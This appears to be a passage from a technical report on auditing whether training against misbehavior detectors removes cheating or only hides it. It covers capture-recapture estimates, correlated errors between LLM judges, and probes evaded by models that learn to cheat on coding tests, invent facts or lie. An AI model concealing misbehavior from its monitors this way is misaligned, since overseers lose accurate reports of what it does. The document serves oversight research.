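Rerunning the untrained model corrects for luck in the first run, but the list still consists of scenarios where that model was weak. A trained model with different weaknesses would do better on them even if it were just as bad overall. In the example, training might replace the 100 high-risk scenarios with a new random set of 100. The trained model would then produce about 9 incidents in the 95 listed scenarios, compared with 27 in the rerun of the untrained model. Over all 1,000 scenarios, each model would produce about 95 incidents.

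OpenAI's system cards include a test called Challenging Prompts, which uses prompts from real use and focuses on cases where OpenAI's existing models did not yet respond ideally. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average use. The GPT-5.5 card also gives older models' scores on this test. This helps to separate real improvement from chance failures in the original conversations, but the test still favors a new model with different weaknesses. Another test in the card measures factual errors in conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for such errors.

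Williams and colleagues checked how well Challenging Prompts predicted changes in real use. They looked at 13 cases in which the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Challenging Prompts predicted the direction of the change correctly in 7 cases, while a uniform sample of real conversations did so in 12. Three of the six wrong predictions from Challenging Prompts involved extremist content, on which no model had failed any test prompts.

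The size of an improvement on challenging prompts could also be misleading. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the failure rate on challenging prompts about nonviolent wrongdoing fell from 7.7% to zero, but in real use the rate fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000 responses.

Regression to the mean can't explain all of these differences. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the failure rate on Challenging Prompts rose in eight of nine categories, whereas regression to the mean would have lowered it. The comparison is good evidence that tests built from past failures are a poor guide to the overall failure rate, but it does not separate regression to the mean from other effects of selecting the prompts.

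Fresh scenarios avoid the problem if the auditor chooses them without considering how any model performed on them. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the same research, lists selection bias as a weakness of traditional tests and uses a representative sample of recent conversations to address it. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

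When misbehavior is too rare for a random sample to catch, an auditor can look for difficult scenarios by their content instead of their past results. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a classifier to predict unsafe responses from the text of a prompt, and scored each prompt with a version of the classifier that had not seen that prompt's results. Among the prompts that had produced no unsafe response from Qwen in five runs, 41% of the highest-scoring tenth produced at least one in the longer round, compared with 16% of the whole group.

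A lucky or unlucky run can't affect a prompt's own score under this method, so choosing prompts by score doesn't cause the kind of fall seen in the 95 scenarios. But the scores still reflect which prompts were difficult for the untrained model, and the auditor has to weight the results to estimate the overall misbehavior rate.

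## Can a second detector confirm that the behavior is gone?

Labeling unflagged episodes by hand is slow, so an auditor may run a second detector over them instead. The *training detector* is the one whose flags the developer penalized, and an *audit detector* is a separate one used only to check the result. If the audit detector also finds little misbehavior, the case that the behavior is gone seems stronger, but how much stronger depends on whether the audit detector can catch incidents that the training detector misses.

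Suppose training has concealed the misbehavior in the running example, so 400 of the 10,000 episodes are still incidents. Of these, 38 are an obvious kind that both detectors usually recognize, and 362 are a new kind that neither recognizes. The table shows how the two detectors classify the 400 incidents.

| | Audit detector flags | Audit detector misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training detector flags | 21 | 9 | 30 |
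| Training detector misses | 6 | 364 | 370 |
| Total | 27 | 373 | 400 |

The audit detector flags 70% of the incidents that the training detector caught (21 of 30), but less than 2% of those that the training detector missed (6 of 370). If the detectors' misses were independent, these two percentages would be the same. An audit detector that flagged 70% of both groups would have found about 259 of the 370 missed incidents, and the auditor would have known that the misbehavior was still there.

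### Agreement on all episodes

Two detectors can agree on nearly every episode even when concealed misbehavior remains, so high agreement doesn't confirm that it is gone. If each detector in the table also raises 10 false flags, on different episodes, the two agree on 99.65% of the 10,000 episodes. They would agree on the same number if training had removed all the misbehavior except the 38 obvious incidents. If their misses were independent and their recalls just as low, they would still agree on 99.3%. Agreement is high in all three cases because most episodes are innocent and both detectors rarely flag innocent ones.

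Accurate models agree for a similar reason. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that two independent models with 90% accuracy will agree on at least 81% of questions, because both are usually right. They build on a measure called error consistency, which corrects for this:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

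Agreement here means that both models are right or both are wrong. The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. Error consistency is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that are always right or wrong together.

An auditor should calculate this statistic on incidents alone. On the 400 incidents in the table, it is 0.72, whereas detectors with independent misses would score 0. Over all 10,000 episodes, the same independent detectors would score about 0.9, because both are nearly always right about innocent episodes and usually wrong about incidents. The auditor therefore needs to know which episodes are incidents, including those that neither detector flagged.

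### Estimating what both detectors missed

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by tagging a first catch, releasing it and counting how many tagged animals turn up in a second catch. Epidemiologists use the same method to count deaths or cases of disease that their records have missed. For two detectors, the formula, known as the Lincoln–Petersen estimator, is:

estimated incidents = (caught by detector A × caught by detector B) / caught by both

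In the example, the audit detector caught 21 (70%) of the training detector's 30 incidents. If it also catches 70% of all incidents, the 27 it caught imply a total of 30 × 27/21, or about 39. The true number is 400, but this estimate is close to the 38 incidents that would remain if training had removed the misbehavior.

The usual 95% interval for this estimate ends at about 43, so the result looks precise as well as reassuring. The auditor can also estimate how many incidents both detectors missed by multiplying the number that only the first caught by the number that only the second caught, then dividing by the number that both caught. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* uses this formula to estimate deaths missing from both official and church records. Here it gives 9 × 6/21, or about 3 incidents, but both detectors missed 364.

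These calculations assume that people have read the flagged episodes and discarded the false flags. Using all 40 flags from the training detector and all 37 from the audit detector would raise the estimate to about 70, which is still far too low.

The estimate fails because each detector is more likely to catch an incident that the other catches. Epidemiologists call this positive dependence, and it leads them to underestimate the total number of cases. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* describes how it can arise in Norway. If the police and the labor inspectorate know about a fatal accident at work, the physician who examines the body has probably heard about it and is likely to record the death as work-related.

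Detectors can also be dependent because some cases are harder for both to catch. *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017* notes that people with mild whooping cough are less likely to be tested, to test positive and to appear in surveillance reports. It uses an estimator that gives a lower bound on the number of cases. An auditor who suspects that two detectors miss the same cases should likewise treat 39 as a rough minimum.

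When researchers know that two sources depend on each other, they sometimes merge them. The Bohol study combined two highly interdependent sets of official records before comparing them with the church records. For the same reason, an auditor should probably count two judges as one detector if they use the same model and nearly the same prompt.

### How far dependence can lower the estimate

The effect of dependence can be written as a single extra term. Dendukuri and Joseph (2001), in *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests*, use formulas that Vacek published in 1985. If two detectors have recalls *r*₁ and *r*₂, then among incidents:

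probability that both flag = *r*₁ × *r*₂ + *c*

probability that neither flags = (1 − *r*₁) × (1 − *r*₂) + *c*

The term *c* is the *conditional covariance*, meaning the covariance among incidents only. It is zero if the misses are independent. When it is positive, the detectors catch and miss more of the same incidents than independent detectors would. In the table, 21 of 400 incidents (5.25%) are flagged by both detectors. Independent detectors with the same recalls would both flag about 0.5%, so *c* is about 0.047. A separate covariance for innocent episodes describes whether the detectors raise the same false alarms.

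The covariance can't exceed the smaller recall minus *r*₁ × *r*₂, which is 0.062 here. At that limit, the less sensitive detector catches nothing that the other misses, and the two-detector estimate equals the number of incidents the more sensitive detector caught. If that detector has 90% recall, dependence can make the estimate at most 10% too low. If its recall is 7.5%, the estimate can be as low as about 1/13 of the true number. The method is safe when the auditor knows that at least one detector has high recall, but the auditor is using the method to find out whether one does.

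*Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2017) examines how a hidden difference between patients creates this covariance. When there are two groups of incidents, one easier to detect than the other, the formula is:

*c* = *s* × (1 − *s*) × *d*₁ × *d*₂

Here *s* is the share of easy incidents, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the differences in each detector's recall between easy and hard incidents. The paper found that the covariance is largest when there are two groups and the difference between them strongly affects both tests, as in the example, where both detectors catch most of the obvious incidents and none of the new kind.

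Milder differences between incidents cause much less error. Suppose half the incidents are easy and half are hard, and each detector catches 90% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones. The covariance is then 0.0225, and the two-detector estimate is only about 4% too low. In the paper's simulations, ignoring dependence usually caused little bias, even when the hidden difference had a moderate effect. Ordinary variation in difficulty is therefore a smaller worry than training that changes most of the misbehavior into a form neither detector recognizes.

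### Latent-class models

Medical statisticians have more elaborate methods for estimating the accuracy of tests without ground truth. In a *latent-class model*, each patient's true condition is an unobserved category, and the statistician estimates the prevalence and error rates that best explain the pattern of test results.

In a well-known version, *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) applies two tests to two populations with different disease rates. Each population gives four counts (positive on both tests, on only the first, on only the second, or on neither). The four must add up to the number of people tested, so only three are independent, and two populations give six. There are also six unknowns: the prevalence in each population and the false-positive and false-negative rates of each test.

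Hui and Walter used the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, with data from 555 people in a school district and 1,322 in a sanatorium study. They estimated a prevalence of 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium, and false-negative rates of 3.4% for the Mantoux test and 3.1% for the Tine. A study of 362 patients with tuberculosis proven by bacterial culture had found similar false-negative rates, 3.0% and 3.3%.

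The method requires each test to have the same accuracy in both populations, and the tests' errors to be independent among people with the same true condition. *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) lists both among the standard assumptions. Hui and Walter considered independence reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test. Their own example used two closely related skin tests, but both caught about 97% of cases, so dependence could have distorted the result only slightly.

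An auditor might use the untrained and trained models as the two populations, since their misbehavior rates should differ. Suppose the audit detector caught 71% of the 400 incidents before training, independently of the training detector. If the model then learned to conceal its misbehavior, the method would estimate that the misbehavior rate had fallen from 4% to about 0.4%, with recall still near 80% for the training detector and 71% for the audit detector. These estimates would fit the counts almost perfectly, but the method assumes that recall did not change, so it cannot be used to detect a drop in recall.

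The auditor could instead compare two sets of tasks on the trained model, one with more cheating than the other. Recall might then be the same in both sets, but both detectors would still miss the same new kind of incident, and the statistical model would classify those incidents as innocent.

### Why the counts cannot reveal the dependence

In the running example, removal and concealment produce the same observable counts. Both detectors flag 21 episodes, the training detector alone flags 19 (including 10 false flags), the audit detector alone flags 16, and neither flags 9,944. A statistical method that uses only these four numbers must give the same answer in both cases.

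Dendukuri and Joseph describe a medical case in which the possible answers are even further apart. Researchers gave 162 Cambodian refugees in Canada two tests for *Strongyloides*, a parasitic worm. A stool examination was positive for 40 of them (25%) and a blood test for 125 (77%). The prevalence is 25% if the stool examination is perfect and 77% if the blood test is perfect, in which case the stool examination misses most infections. The data are also consistent with everyone being infected.

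Testing more patients would not settle the question, because two tests give three independent pieces of information and there are at least five unknowns. Allowing for dependence between the tests adds two more unknowns, one for infected people and one for uninfected people. Dendukuri and Joseph note that standard methods need at least four tests to estimate everything, including dependence. With fewer tests, they use a Bayesian model that incorporates experts' beliefs, such as that the stool examination has a sensitivity of 7% to 47%. The answer then depends heavily on those beliefs, however large the sample.

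A third test is enough to fit a latent-class model in a single population if all three make independent errors. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives the formulas for that case and warns that they "clearly have no basis" when independence fails. An auditor also can't rely on the fit to choose the right form of dependence, because with only a few tests, models that assume different forms may fit so similarly that the data can't distinguish them. *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) showed that assuming the wrong form can bias the estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence.

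Reading every episode that at least one detector flagged does not solve the problem either. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* (Broemeling, 2011) describes a hypothetical study of 82 patients who have both a CT and an MRI scan for lung cancer. Only the 61 patients with at least one positive scan have a biopsy. CT finds 26 of the confirmed cancers and MRI finds 23, so CT's sensitivity is about 1.13 times MRI's. But nobody can estimate either sensitivity, because some of the 21 patients with two negative scans may also have cancer.

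The running example has the same gap. The training detector catches 30 incidents and the audit detector catches 27, so the ratio of their recalls is 1.11 whether the misbehavior was removed or concealed. Together they catch 36 incidents, which is 95% of the total after removal and 9% after concealment.

According to a summary from the National Institutes of Health, Albert and Dodd found in a follow-up paper that the assumed form of dependence between the tests has little effect on the estimates if even a small percentage of cases have a definitive test result. For an audit, those cases have to include episodes that neither detector flagged.

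### Judges that training never used

Training against one detector can weaken others, as it did when Wong and colleagues trained against a judge in coding runs. The table shows how much accuracy that judge and three others given the same prompt lost on cheating answers in the first three runs.

| Judge | Used in training | Fall in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Yes | 43% | Not given |
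| DeepSeek V4 Flash | No | 34% | 19% to 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | No | 33% | 14% to 51% |
| GLM 5.1 | No | 30% | 12% to 48% |

The three unused judges lost 70% to 80% as much accuracy as the training judge, even though they come from different companies and the model had never received a reward or penalty from any of them. An auditor who checked the result with one of them would have overestimated how much cheating had disappeared.

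Three runs are too few to say how large the effect usually is, and the intervals are wide. But none of the intervals includes zero, so some loss of accuracy is likely in this setting. Wong and colleagues caution that the result may have occurred because the judges or prompts were not strong enough. A different prompt might also have made the judges' errors less alike.

They also looked for features of cheating answers that might mislead a judge. A block of explanation after the code appeared in 5% of cheating answers from runs trained without a detector and 29% of those from runs trained against a judge. Printed test cases with labels rose from 5% to 21%. A reassuring explanation could plausibly mislead any judge that reads it, which would account for some of the shared loss. But each feature had a correlation of only −0.03 with the judge's accuracy, so neither explains much of the loss by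 itself.

The simulated detectors mentioned earlier show why the pattern of errors matters. Wong and colleagues created them by flipping ground-truth labels at random until the labels were 90%, 70% or 50% accurate. In training, the 90% and 70% versions did at least as well as real detectors of equal or higher accuracy.

The model can't learn to exploit random errors, because no way of writing an answer makes a miss more likely. Random errors would also make a second detector valuable, because two detectors that each independently miss a random 30% of incidents would together miss only 9%. The simulated detectors show that unrelated errors are useful, but not how to build a detector that has them. They required ground truth, so developers can't use them in practice.

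### Shared errors between language models

Two large studies of language models suggest that choosing a second judge from another company is not enough to make its errors unrelated to the first's. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* similarly argues that its two data sources are plausibly independent because different organizations produced them, but acknowledges that it could not assess this with only two sources.

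In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
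| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also did so, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared company and architecture. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

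These percentages do not translate directly into a rate of shared misses. A detector usually gives a yes-or-no verdict, so two detectors that both miss an incident always give the same wrong answer. The auditor needs to know how often both detectors miss the same incidents, which Kim and colleagues' main measure leaves out.

Goel and colleagues come closer with CAPA, a measure that extends error consistency to questions with several answers and accounts for the probability each model assigned to each answer. For yes-or-no questions where only the final answers are known, it is the same as error consistency. They divided 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and used CAPA to compare each model only with models from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions,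 so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

Similarity also affects how a judge grades another model. Goel and colleagues had nine judges decide whether other models' answers were right, without showing them the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%). Across all nine judges, models that resembled the judge received higher scores even after the researchers controlled for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65).

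Kim and colleagues explain that shared errors can inflate a model's score, because a judge that would give the same wrong answer marks it as correct. They recommend calibrating each pair of model and judge against ground truth. An audit detector that resembles the audited model could be too lenient for the same reason, even if it has little in common with the training detector.

Both studies tested knowledge and reasoning, not the ability to detect misbehavior, and the similarities they found between models arose without any training against a judge. Their results are a reason not to assume by default that two judges err independently, but an auditor can't work out from them how many incidents a particular pair will miss.

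### Detectors that read different evidence

A better way to address shared misses is to use an audit detector that examines different evidence from the training detector. On a coding task, a program could compare the test files before and after the model's work, or run the original tests again. An explanation that persuades a judge has no effect on either check. Wong and colleagues used this kind of check as ground truth, so they could count cheating that the judges had missed.

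Suppose the auditor in the running example adds a file check that catches 60% of the 400 incidents, whether or not the judges recognize them. It finds 240, including 18 of the 30 that the training detector caught. For this pair, the two-detector formula gives 30 × 240/18, or 400 incidents. The estimate from the two judges was only 39, and this contradiction shows that the judges' misses are not independent.

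*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because assessing dependence always takes one more source than the number being assessed. But a third source can only expose a blind spot it doesn't share. If the auditor had added another judge that also recognized only the obvious incidents, all three pairs of detectors could have given estimates near 38.

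A check on files or tests can also miss misbehavior. A model can write a program that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected outputs without solving the problem. Checking whether the test files were changed won't reveal this, and neither will rerunning the original tests. New tests with different inputs are more likely to expose it. For lies or flattery, there may be no file or test result to examine, so the auditor needs other outside information, such as the physicians' replies in the medical experiment.

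Detectors that read different evidence can still miss the same incidents. Dendukuri and Joseph explain that a stool examination is more sensitive in a severe infection because there are more parasites to see. If severity also affects a blood test, both tests will tend to miss mild infections, even though they look for different signs. Similarly, if a model changes one line of test code in a long session, both a judge that reads the transcript and a person who skims the changed files may miss it.

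### When the audit detector fires and when it stays silent

An audit detector provides stronger evidence when it finds misbehavior than when it finds none. Suppose it flags 300 of 10,000 episodes after training, and people confirm that 280 of them are incidents. The true misbehavior rate is then at least 2.8%, and removal can't explain the fall in the training detector's flags. This conclusion holds whatever the two detectors have in common, and the auditor doesn't need to know the audit detector's recall to reach it.

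The flags need checking because many could be false. Even a few confirmed incidents that the training detector missed don't prove concealment, since the audit detector would also find six of them in the scenario where training removed the behavior.

If the audit detector finds only the 27 incidents expected if training removed the misbehavior, the conclusion depends on how likely that detector is to share the training detector's blind spot. Suppose the auditor initially considers removal and concealment equally likely, and thinks that if training concealed the misbehavior, there is a 50% chance that the audit detector misses the same incidents. A low count is then about twice as likely under removal as under concealment, so the auditor's probability of removal should rise from 50% to 67%. It should rise to 83% if the chance of a shared blind spot is 20%, and only to 56% if the chance is 80%.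 Running the same audit detector on more episodes would not raise these figures, because a shared blind spot would hide incidents in the new episodes too.

The auditor can measure the blind spot instead of guessing at it by running the audit detector on misses that people have found. If the behavior is concealed, the random sample of 500 unflagged episodes described earlier would contain about 19 misses. An audit detector with 70% recall, whose misses are independent of the first detector's, should flag about 13 of them, while the one in the table would probably flag none.

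## Can recall measured before training be used after it?

All the reliable checks described so far require people to label episodes from the trained model. A developer can avoid that work by using recall measured before training to correct the new flag rate, but only if the detector catches the same share of incidents after training as before. Penalizing flagged episodes tends to change that share.

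### The correction with the old recall

The correction is the Rogan–Gladen estimator introduced earlier. It subtracts the false-positive rate from the flag rate, then divides by recall minus the false-positive rate. With the trained model's flag rate of 0.4%, the false-positive rate of 0.1% and the old recall of 80%, the estimate is:

(0.004 − 0.001) / (0.80 − 0.001) = 0.0038, or 0.38%

This matches the 38 incidents in the removal case. But the developer would also get 0.38% after concealment, when the true rate is still 4%, because the three inputs would be the same.

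The confidence interval would not reveal the mistake. Edwards and colleagues give the variance formula from Rogan and Gladen's 1978 paper, which allows for chance errors in all three inputs:

variance = [*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *r*(1 − *r*)*p*²/*m* + *f*(1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)²/*k*] / (*r* − *f*)²

Here *q* is the flag rate among *n* episodes, *p* is the estimated true rate, *r* is the recall measured on *m* incidents, and *f* is the false-positive rate measured on *k* innocent episodes. If the developer used the 400 incidents and 9,600 innocent episodes from before training, the 95% interval would run from 0.20% to 0.55%. This interval allows for the 80% recall estimate having been slightly wrong before training, but not for a change in recall since then. Edwards and colleagues rule out such a change by requiring estimates of sensitivity and specificity that are "transportable" to the main study.

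### Comparing flag rates as a ratio

A developer may care less about the exact rate than about how much it has fallen. If recall is constant, it cancels out of that comparison, so the developer doesn't even need to know it. With the same false-positive rate *f* before and after training:

(flag rate after − *f*) / (flag rate before − *f*) = (true rate after / true rate before) × (recall after − *f*) / (recall before − *f*)

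The rate of detected misbehavior fell from 3.2% before training to 0.3% after it, a ratio of about 0.09. If recall stayed the same, misbehavior has fallen by about 91%, whether that recall is 80% or 40%. If recall changed, the same ratio can have other causes. For example, if training only concealed the misbehavior, its true rate is unchanged and recall has fallen to about 9% of its earlier value.

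*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) relies on this kind of cancellation. It measures how often models that describe images favor the Chinese government's official narrative on sensitive subjects. Two language models judged 21,708 responses. On a sample of 200 that three human experts also labeled, the judges caught only 44% and 46% of the responses that most of the experts considered slanted. Yang and colleagues argue that such low recall makes the estimated rates too low but largely cancels when they compare groups by odds ratios. Odds ratios are close to ratios of rates when the behavior is rare.

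Their own results give some reason for doubt. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged responses as slanted 3.24 times as often for models from Chinese developers as for other models. For GPT-5.5, the ratio was 1.61. If each judge had caught the same share of slanted responses in both groups, with few false positives, the two ratios should have been close. Most of both judges' flags were right (86% and 95% in the sample), so at least one judge's error rates probably differed between the groups.

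Nobody had trained those models to satisfy the judges. Training against a detector can itself change recall, because it penalizes only the incidents that the detector flags. The incidents that survive training are therefore likely to be harder to detect than the ones on which the developer measured recall.

### Label shift

The Rogan–Gladen correction works when the proportion of incidents changes but incidents and innocent episodes each look the same as before. Machine-learning researchers call this *label shift*. In 2018, Zachary Lipton and colleagues published a correction for label shift that uses a classifier's measured error rates. With only two classes, it is equivalent to the Rogan–Gladen formula.

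The correction does well under label shift, when the proportion of positive cases differs between the calibration data, where the true labels are known, and the test data. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested it under these conditions and found an average error of less than 0.7 percentage points, while the paper's own method was off by as much as 14 points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also concludes that the estimator remains unbiased when the calibration and test data differ. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* explains that this requires the judge's verdict to depend only on whether an answer is correct, and not, for example, on which model wrote it. Epidemiologists need the same condition to track a disease over time. *From case counts to probability sampling*, a simulation of disease surveillance, describes the estimator as unbiased "under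 constant test characteristics".

A judge can violate the condition even when nobody has trained a model against it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* had judges grade two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. It summarized each judge's accuracy by Youden's index:

*J* = sensitivity + specificity − 1 = recall − false-positive rate

*J*, the denominator of the correction, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The table gives the results for both judges. "Recall" here means the share of correct answers that the judge accepts.

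| Subject | Judge | *J* on Gemma's answers | *J* on Qwen's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Math | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges were much less accurate on Gemma's answers than on Qwen's. Correcting both models' scores with error rates measured on only one of them could make the better model appear worse with high confidence. In a simulation where *J* was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, this shared correction made the comparison more biased than using the judge's raw verdicts.

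A developer who applies the old recall to the trained model makes the same kind of comparison, but between the untrained and trained models instead of Gemma and Qwen. The paper recommends first measuring *J* on both models and checking whether the difference is compatible with zero, which it considers necessary but not sufficient. After successful removal, this check may be nearly useless, because a sample with only eight incidents is compatible with almost any change in recall.

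### A third explanation for the 40 flags

Recall can also fall when the model has learned nothing new about avoiding the detector. Suppose the model cheated blatantly in 300 of the 400 incidents before training, and the detector caught 290 of those (97%). In the other 100, it cheated subtly, and the detector caught 30. Overall recall was 320 out of 400, or 80%, as before.

Now suppose training removes all the blatant cheating and leaves the subtle cheating unchanged. The detector still catches 30 of the 100 subtle incidents and raises 10 false flags, so the total is again 40 flags. The table compares this *selective removal* with the two earlier cases.

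| | Before training | Removal | Selective removal | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 400 | 38 | 100 | 400 |
| True rate | 4% | 0.38% | 1% | 4% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% | 30% | 7.5% |
| Misses | 80 | 8 | 70 | 370 |
| Estimate using the old recall | 4% | 0.38% | 0.38% | 0.38% |

Selective removal is a real improvement, since the true rate has fallen by three quarters. But the old recall suggests a fall of more than nine tenths, and the true rate is 2.7 times the estimate. An auditor who measures recall again and finds that it has dropped from 80% to 30% could make the opposite mistake and conclude that training taught the model to hide. In fact, the detector is exactly as good at catching each kind of cheating as it was before. Only the *case mix*, the proportions of easy-to-detect and hard-to-detect incidents, has changed:

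recall before = 0.75 × 97% + 0.25 × 30% = 80%

recall after = 0 × 97% + 1 × 30% = 30%

Medical researchers call this the *spectrum effect*. A test is usually more sensitive in patients with advanced disease than in those with mild or early disease, so the sensitivity measured in one hospital may not apply in another. If a drug cured only the severe worm infections, which the stool examination described earlier detects best, the examination's overall sensitivity would drop, even though neither the test nor the remaining infections had changed.

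A change in the mix of cases can make flags fall while the behavior becomes more common. Yang and colleagues found that a simple method for detecting refusals caught 73% of explicit refusals but only 4.6% of slanted descriptions. They also found that across four successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen image models, refusals fell from 9.0% of responses to 4.6%, while slanted descriptions rose from 4.8% to 33.0%.

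Suppose an auditor counts both as censorship and measures it with the refusal detector. If each of the two recalls stays the same across generations, no response counts as both kinds, and there are no false flags, the detector flags about 6.8% of the oldest model's responses and 4.9% of the newest's, even though actual censorship rises from 13.8% to 37.6%. The detector's overall recall falls from 49% to 13%. The study gives no evidence that anyone trained these models against such a detector, and the models also differ in size and design.

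Selective removal may not last if training continues. With the recalls in the example and the coding rewards and penalty used by Wong and colleagues, blatant cheating would earn about 0.6 points on average and subtle cheating 2.6. An honest attempt would earn about 1.55 at the 35% success rate in their calculation. Training with these rewards would therefore favor subtle cheating, and selective removal could turn into concealment.

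### Telling selective removal from concealment

Sorting the 30 flagged incidents by kind can help if an auditor knows the detector's recall for each kind of misbehavior. The auditor can then divide each count by the recall for that kind and add the results. After ordinary removal, about 27 of the flagged incidents would be blatant and 3 subtle, which gives 27/0.97 + 3/0.30, or about 38 incidents. After selective removal, all 30 would be subtle, which gives 30/0.30 = 100. Both estimates are right, since 30 flagged incidents can correspond to anywhere from about 31 actual incidents, if all are blatant, to 100, if all are subtle. Edwards and colleagues recommend a similar approach in epidemiology when a test's accuracy differs between groups.

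The estimate for subtle incidents is less certain because it is based on fewer cases. Catching 30 out of 100 gives a 95% interval for recall of about 21% to 40%. That uncertainty alone means there could be from 75 to about 140 subtle incidents.

This method assumes that training has not changed recall for any kind of cheating and has not produced a new kind. If the model has learned a kind that the detector never flags, the estimate will leave it out, because none of the flagged incidents will be of that kind.

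The number of misses is a better test of whether something new has appeared. Before training, the detector missed 80 incidents in 10,000 episodes. If training only removes incidents, and the detector treats the remaining ones as before, that number can't rise. It is 8 after removal and 70 after selective removal, but 370 after concealment. A random sample of 500 unflagged episodes should contain about 4 misses before training, 3 or 4 after selective removal and 19 after concealment, so the rise after concealment would be easy to see.

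Milder concealment would be harder to detect. In the earlier case with 150 incidents and a recall of 20%, the sample should contain about 6 misses, which is too close to 4 to show a change. Concealment can also occur without a rise in misses if training replaces some blatant incidents with new, unflagged ones while removing enough of the old subtle ones.

Misses could rise because of the penalty, or because other parts of the training made the model misbehave in new ways. The developer could check by training the same model in the same way without the penalty. If unflagged misbehavior becomes just as common in that run, the penalty is probably not the cause.

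### A probe that missed most invented facts

In real experiments, it is often hard to tell why recall is lower after training. Wong and colleagues used a probe to detect invented facts in biographies. Its recall was 68% on the dataset used to train it, but only about 30% on the misbehavior that emerged as the model learned to invent facts. If a developer used 68% in the correction when recall was 30%, the estimated rate of misbehavior would be less than half the true rate, even with no false positives.

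The difference could have at least three causes. The model may have learned to avoid the probe. Its invented facts may also have always differed from the examples in the dataset, since Wong and colleagues trained their standard probes on data from outside the environments. Detectors also usually do better on the data used to train them than on new data. The two recall figures alone aren't enough to tell which of these explanations apply.

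For the coding task, Wong and colleagues distinguished two ways of evading a probe. In *semantic evasion*, the model writes answers that the probe would already have missed before training. In *representation evasion*, the model's internal activations change so that the probe gives the same text a lower score. To separate the two, the researchers ran the trained model's answers through the original model and applied the probe to that model's activations. A low score on this test could not result from changes in the trained model's activations.

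In all the runs with a probe penalty, semantic evasion came first, and the model's activations shifted only after cheating had become common. During the early stage, a developer who tests the probe on a fixed set of old cheating answers may therefore see no drop in recall. The probe still recognizes those answers, but the model is now cheating in other ways. Testing the finished model shows both kinds of evasion but not the order in which they arose.

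### Lie detectors on models trained to lie

Recall can fall sharply even when training doesn't involve a detector. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors in two settings. In one, a prompt gave the model a reason to lie about trivia questions it could answer correctly. In the other, the researchers had trained the model to lie. They made 13 such models from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. One of these models acts on a belief that the user is female, for example by using feminine forms when it translates into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked.

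The detectors worked in different ways:

- The *Apollo probe* reads the model's activations while it gives its answer.
- The *Did-You-Lie probe* asks the model whether it lied and reads its activations as it says yes or no.
- The *unrelated-questions classifier* asks 50 unrelated questions after the answer and looks at how likely the model is to say yes to each.
- The *reasoning judge* is another language model that reads the first model's written reasoning and its answer.

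The table shows median balanced accuracy for the three detectors that do not read the reasoning. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, so *J* = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | *J*, prompted lies | *J*, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
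| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.00 |

When *J* is zero, the detector flags lies and honest answers at the same rate, so its overall flag rate doesn't depend on how often the model lies. Using the correct *J* in the formula would mean dividing by zero, which would at least alert the developer to the problem. A developer who used the old *J* of 0.70 would still get an estimate, but it would be unrelated to how often the model lies.

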